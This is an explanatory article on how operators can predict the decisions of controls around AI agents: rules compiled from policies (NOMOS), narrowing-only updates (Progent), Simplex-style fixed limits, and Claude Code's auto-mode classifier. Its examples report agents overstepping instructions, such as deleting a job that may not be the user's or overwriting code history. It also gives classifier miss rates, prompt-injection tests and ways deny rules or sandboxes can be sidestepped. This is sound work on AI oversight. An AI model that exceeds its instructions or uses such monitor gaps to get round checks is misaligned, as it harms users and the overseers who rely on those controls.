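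Tests can give a weaker forecast. If a judge wrongly blocks 4 in 1,000 harmless actions in a test, an operator can expect about 40 false denials in the next 10,000 harmless actions. The forecast fails if the traffic changes, and an attacker will look for actions the judge gets wrong.

It also fails if the operator changes the judge. Yu and colleagues had a judge model read the whole conversation before each change to an airline booking. One version did about as well as NOMOS's fixed rules, but with a locally run model as the judge, the agent completed only 16 percent of the tasks in every one of five attempts, compared with 32 percent under the rules.

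Anthropic uses a model as a judge anyway, because whether an action is harmful can depend on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. A rule that forbids the delete command would prevent this mistake, but it would also stop people from cancelling their own jobs. A rule that checks who owns each job could still let the agent delete the wrong one if the user owns several. In Yang's tests of AgentTrust, model judges also succeeded on intent-dependent actions where extra rules had not helped.

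These cases show that something has to judge intent, but not that its verdict should be final. Several published designs include such a judge and limit what its verdict can change.

### Letting a model draft the rules

NOMOS uses a model's judgment only to draft its rules, before the agent starts work. The model chooses from a fixed list of conditions, 34 across three kinds of business, and can propose only rules that block an action when a condition holds. In an earlier version that let the model write rules freely, some were inverted and blocked exactly what the policy permitted. The model also drafts the rules five times, and NOMOS keeps only those that appear in a majority of the drafts.

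A checking program then compares every draft with the tools' specifications. It found structural defects in 36.7 percent of the drafts for an airline and 13.2 percent of those for a shop.

| Defect | Airline, 79 drafts | Shop, 53 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Reads a value that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can ever meet | 5 | 0 |
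| Demands the customer's confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks the tool needed to meet its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| All structural defects | 29 | 7 |

The counts cover all five rounds of drafting, so a recurring mistake can be counted several times. After the program repaired or rejected the defective drafts and merged the duplicates, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop.

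The shop's policy, for example, tells the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The draft rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that look up who the customer is, so no conversation could have got past that step. The program removed those two tools from the rule and kept the rest.

When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate trial with fresh drafts, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five shop rules could not work. Using a more powerful model didn't remove the problem. Its airline draft included a rule that required authentication in a system with no way to authenticate, which would have blocked all 14 tools. The checks examine one rule at a time, so two rules that each pass can still block each other.

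A rule can also work as written and do the wrong thing. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The drafted rule blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by testing the rule on recorded sessions in which an unprotected agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those sessions (95.9 percent). The same condition also applied to the tool that reconnects a phone line, but it blocked none of the 44 calls to that tool, so only the part about payment requests needed fixing.

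The replay flags any rule that refuses at least 90 percent of the calls to a tool. It flagged nothing for the airline or the shop, although one airline rule refused five of six bookings. Most refusals of this kind happened because the unprotected agent had made a second change on a single confirmation, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a rule is wrong.

Replaying successful sessions can show that a rule is too strict, but not that it is too loose, because a rule that would let an attack through refuses nothing in those sessions and so appears to work. The replay also covers only the kinds of task in the recordings.

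The rules in force stay the same until someone compiles a new version. The operator of the airline's agent can work out a verdict by reading ten rules.

### Why nobody can fully verify the match

Proving that a set of rules matches a written policy requires showing that the two agree on every action in every situation the agent could reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this agreement mutual entailment and explains that nobody can check it directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Unlike a formal rule, a sentence in a policy often doesn't give a definite verdict in each situation.

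How often an agent breaks a policy can depend on how one phrase is read. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. A customer's yes to a list of three changes could count as one confirmation or as three. The unprotected agent broke the policy in 66.3 percent of its changes if each change needs its own confirmation, and in 36.8 percent if one yes covers the whole list. A program can check the rules under either reading, but only the airline can say which one it meant.

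Words such as "sensitive" cause the same trouble, because a rule needs a list or a test of what is sensitive and the policy may supply neither. An automatic checker would need something to interpret the policy, most likely another language model, which can make mistakes. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 159 actions against the policy clauses that their own rule-based checker covered. The model and the checker disagreed on 77. In 30 of those cases, the recorded facts showed that the model was wrong. Four times, it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as having missed a 24-hour deadline. Most of the other disagreements were matters of interpretation.

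Checking the rules against a second, handwritten set doesn't show that they are correct either. The team's handwritten airline rules agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled rules would have made in the recorded sessions. That included the mistaken cabin refusals, which the handwritten rules also made because they contained the same error.

Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE system can also use a model to translate a policy into rules, and they accept that the translation carries no formal guarantee. They check that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule is based on a requirement, which can expose missing and invented rules. They can also search the rules for contradictions and check under what conditions the rules would allow a sensitive action. The cabin rule might well have passed these checks, since it is based on a sentence in the policy.

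An operator who knows the rules can therefore predict the control's decisions, but a manager who knows only the policy would have wrongly expected the cabin change to go through. That manager would also have overestimated the protection, because the compiler drew rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline's policy and eight of the twelve in the shop's.

### Updates that can only narrow

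Even a perfect set of rules stops being perfect when the task changes. Progent can update its rules, but without approval it applies only updates that narrow what the agent may do. The operator therefore knows that any action Progent denies now will stay denied until someone approves an expansion.

The promise covers only one task. The model writes a new policy for each task, and that policy can be broader than the previous task's final one. The promise also covers only denials. An update may remove a permission that the agent needs, so the operator can't promise that the agent will finish the task.

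Narrowing also works as a guarantee only if the terms in the rules keep their meaning, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states explicitly. For example, NOMOS's bank rule allows payments to anyone in the account's history. Each payment to a new payee adds a name to that history, so the rule allows more payees in December than it did in January, but comparing the rule's text in those two months would show no difference.

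If the nightly rewriting could only narrow the rules, the payments assistant would eventually be unable to pay anyone. There has to be a way to widen permissions, and the operator needs to know who controls it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives this authority to users, administrators and developers, and does not let outside content expand permissions by itself. A policy must likewise authorise each exception to a data-flow rule, and the monitor must still check the action that follows.

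An exception needs a limited scope as well as an owner. In NOMOS, a customer's confirmation allows one change. If the change fails, the agent needs a new confirmation before trying again, because an agent that keeps retrying could drift far from what the customer approved.

Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, lets the operator choose whether a person or a rule approves each expansion. Such a rule could grant access only to chosen tools, such as those that read trusted local data. The operator can also have the software refuse every expansion, which keeps the promise but leaves some tasks unfinished, or approve every one, which gives up the promise.

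### A fixed limit around a changing part

Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices met a version of this problem long before AI agents, because the best controller for a machine may be too complex to verify. Lui Sha's answer was the Simplex architecture. Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, as Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out how the parts fit together:

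1. A complex controller, which could be a neural network or a human pilot, steers the machine.
2. A monitor watches for an imminent breach of a safety limit.
3. A simple backup controller continuously works out a safe response.
4. Decision logic passes on one of the two controllers' commands, and switches to the backup when a breach is near.

Safety proofs need to cover only the monitor, the backup controller and the decision logic. Engineers can then upgrade the complex controller safely, according to *S3A* (2012), which extended the design from handling ordinary faults in that controller to handling malware. The paper also reports earlier uses of the design in pacemakers and avionics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can even replace the advance proof for the backup controller.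 In one of its case studies, neural networks flying groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

A firm could do the same with its payments assistant. It could let the nightly model choose the payees and amounts, but cap total payments to new payees at €500 a day in code that the model can't edit. Nobody could predict which payees the model would choose, but the firm would know that payments to new ones couldn't exceed €500 a day.

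Progent supports such a limit. A firm, a developer and a user can each write a fixed policy, in a set order of priority, and the software checks these before the policy the model wrote. Shi and colleagues guarantee that the agent can never make a tool call that the fixed policy doesn't allow. They write this as *A*(*F*, *P*) ⊆ *A*(*F*), where *F* is the fixed policy, *P* is the model's policy and *A* is the set of tool calls that a policy allows.

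The algorithm in the same paper guarantees less. If the fixed policy neither allows nor forbids a call, the model's policy decides and may allow it. Only calls that the fixed policy explicitly forbids are therefore sure to be blocked. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, the fixed policy forbade nothing, so the results don't show how well explicit prohibitions work.

The comparison with aircraft also has limits. Engineers can express a safe distance between two planes in numbers, but the harm in an agent's action may depend on what the user wanted. An agent's usual backup is to refuse, which is safe for a payment but may not be safe halfway through moving a database.

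### How Claude Code combines the pieces

Claude Code puts a model's judgment between fixed rules and an optional sandbox. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model reviews many of the actions that a user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's documentation gives the order of the checks:

1. Rules set by the user or the organisation come first. With a few exceptions, an action that matches an "allow" or "deny" rule gets that verdict at once, and one that matches an "ask" rule brings up a prompt.
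2. Claude Code then allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder, apart from some protected files.
3. The second model, called the classifier, judges nearly everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the tools' results, where hostile text usually arrives, or the agent's own explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones. Anthropic published these error rates:

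| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, among 1,000 generated attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear a false alarm but can't catch anything the first stage missed, so it causes fewer interruptions and more misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

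These rates may not apply to today's product, because Anthropic measured them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The default is now Sonnet 5, and users can choose another model.

Updating the classifier can also make it miss some attacks that it used to catch, even if it catches more overall. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. By contrast, narrowing what a rule allows never makes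 it allow an attack that it used to block.

In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded while auto mode was on. This result is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even with the extra safeguards off.

According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user types "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block uploads of code, but the message may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. For a firmer boundary, an organisation can write "hard" denials that no user request can override, though a model still has to interpret them because they are written in plain English.

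Anthropic recommends deny rules when a guarantee is needed. These rules act before the classifier. Developers can add exceptions that override some of their organisation's softer rules, but Anthropic says these exceptions can't override the organisation's centrally managed deny rules. The classifier ignores exceptions stored in a project's files, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. But a deny rule stops only the commands that match it, so an agent may achieve the same effect another way.

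The sandbox limits which files shell commands can change and which network addresses they can reach, whatever the classifier decides. It doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which the permission rules govern instead. A command that fails inside the sandbox can be rerun outside it with permission, unless the operator disables that option.

A control's worst case also depends on what happens when it fails. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. But if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, according to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026. An operator who relies on the sandbox has to change that setting.

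### How much human approval adds

Anthropic defends the classifier mainly by comparing it with the people it replaces. It reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

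The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers also refused a smaller share as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, so they may have behaved differently from developers with their own code at stake. Anthropic also published the result in support of its own product. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session the testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands.

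Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have helped very little here. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused 6 of those, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

People switch off controls that keep interrupting them. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so the commands they would have allowed go to the classifier.

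Data from real sessions is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they review a single action. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. But they may reject a plan because it is poor engineering, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

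This is a problem for a design such as Progent. The operator can be sure that the software will prompt for approval before it widens a policy, but not that the person will make the right decision. Progent reported zero successful attacks on the assumption that the reviewer was careful. Less frequent prompts should reduce fatigue, but the testers' results early in their sessions suggest that the approver also needs to see why a request is dangerous.

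### What an operator can foretell

No arrangement makes everything predictable. The table shows how much an operator can predict under each arrangement, assuming that every route to a harmful effect passes through the check.

| Arrangement | Single decision | Worst case | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that a model drafts and code enforces | Yes, from the rules | Yes, from the rules | Only if someone controls when new rules take effect |
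| Updates that can only narrow | Until the next update | Today's permissions, until someone approves more | Yes, within one task |
| Exceptions with separate authority | No | Whatever the approver may grant | Only the approver can widen permissions |
| Fixed limit around an adaptive part | Only for what the limit forbids | Yes | Not inside the limit |
| Model classifier | No, only error rates | No | No |
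| A person's approval for every action | No | No | Tends to weaken during a session |

The firm with the nightly rewriting could use several of these together. With a fixed cap, it would know in advance that mistakes about new payees can cost at most €500 a day. The software could apply narrower rules automatically and hold any wider ones until a manager approves them. If each new set of rules also waited a day before taking effect, the firm could first read it and replay it over past payments. The firm still couldn't say today whether the assistant will be able to pay a new plumber next Tuesday, but it would know by Monday.
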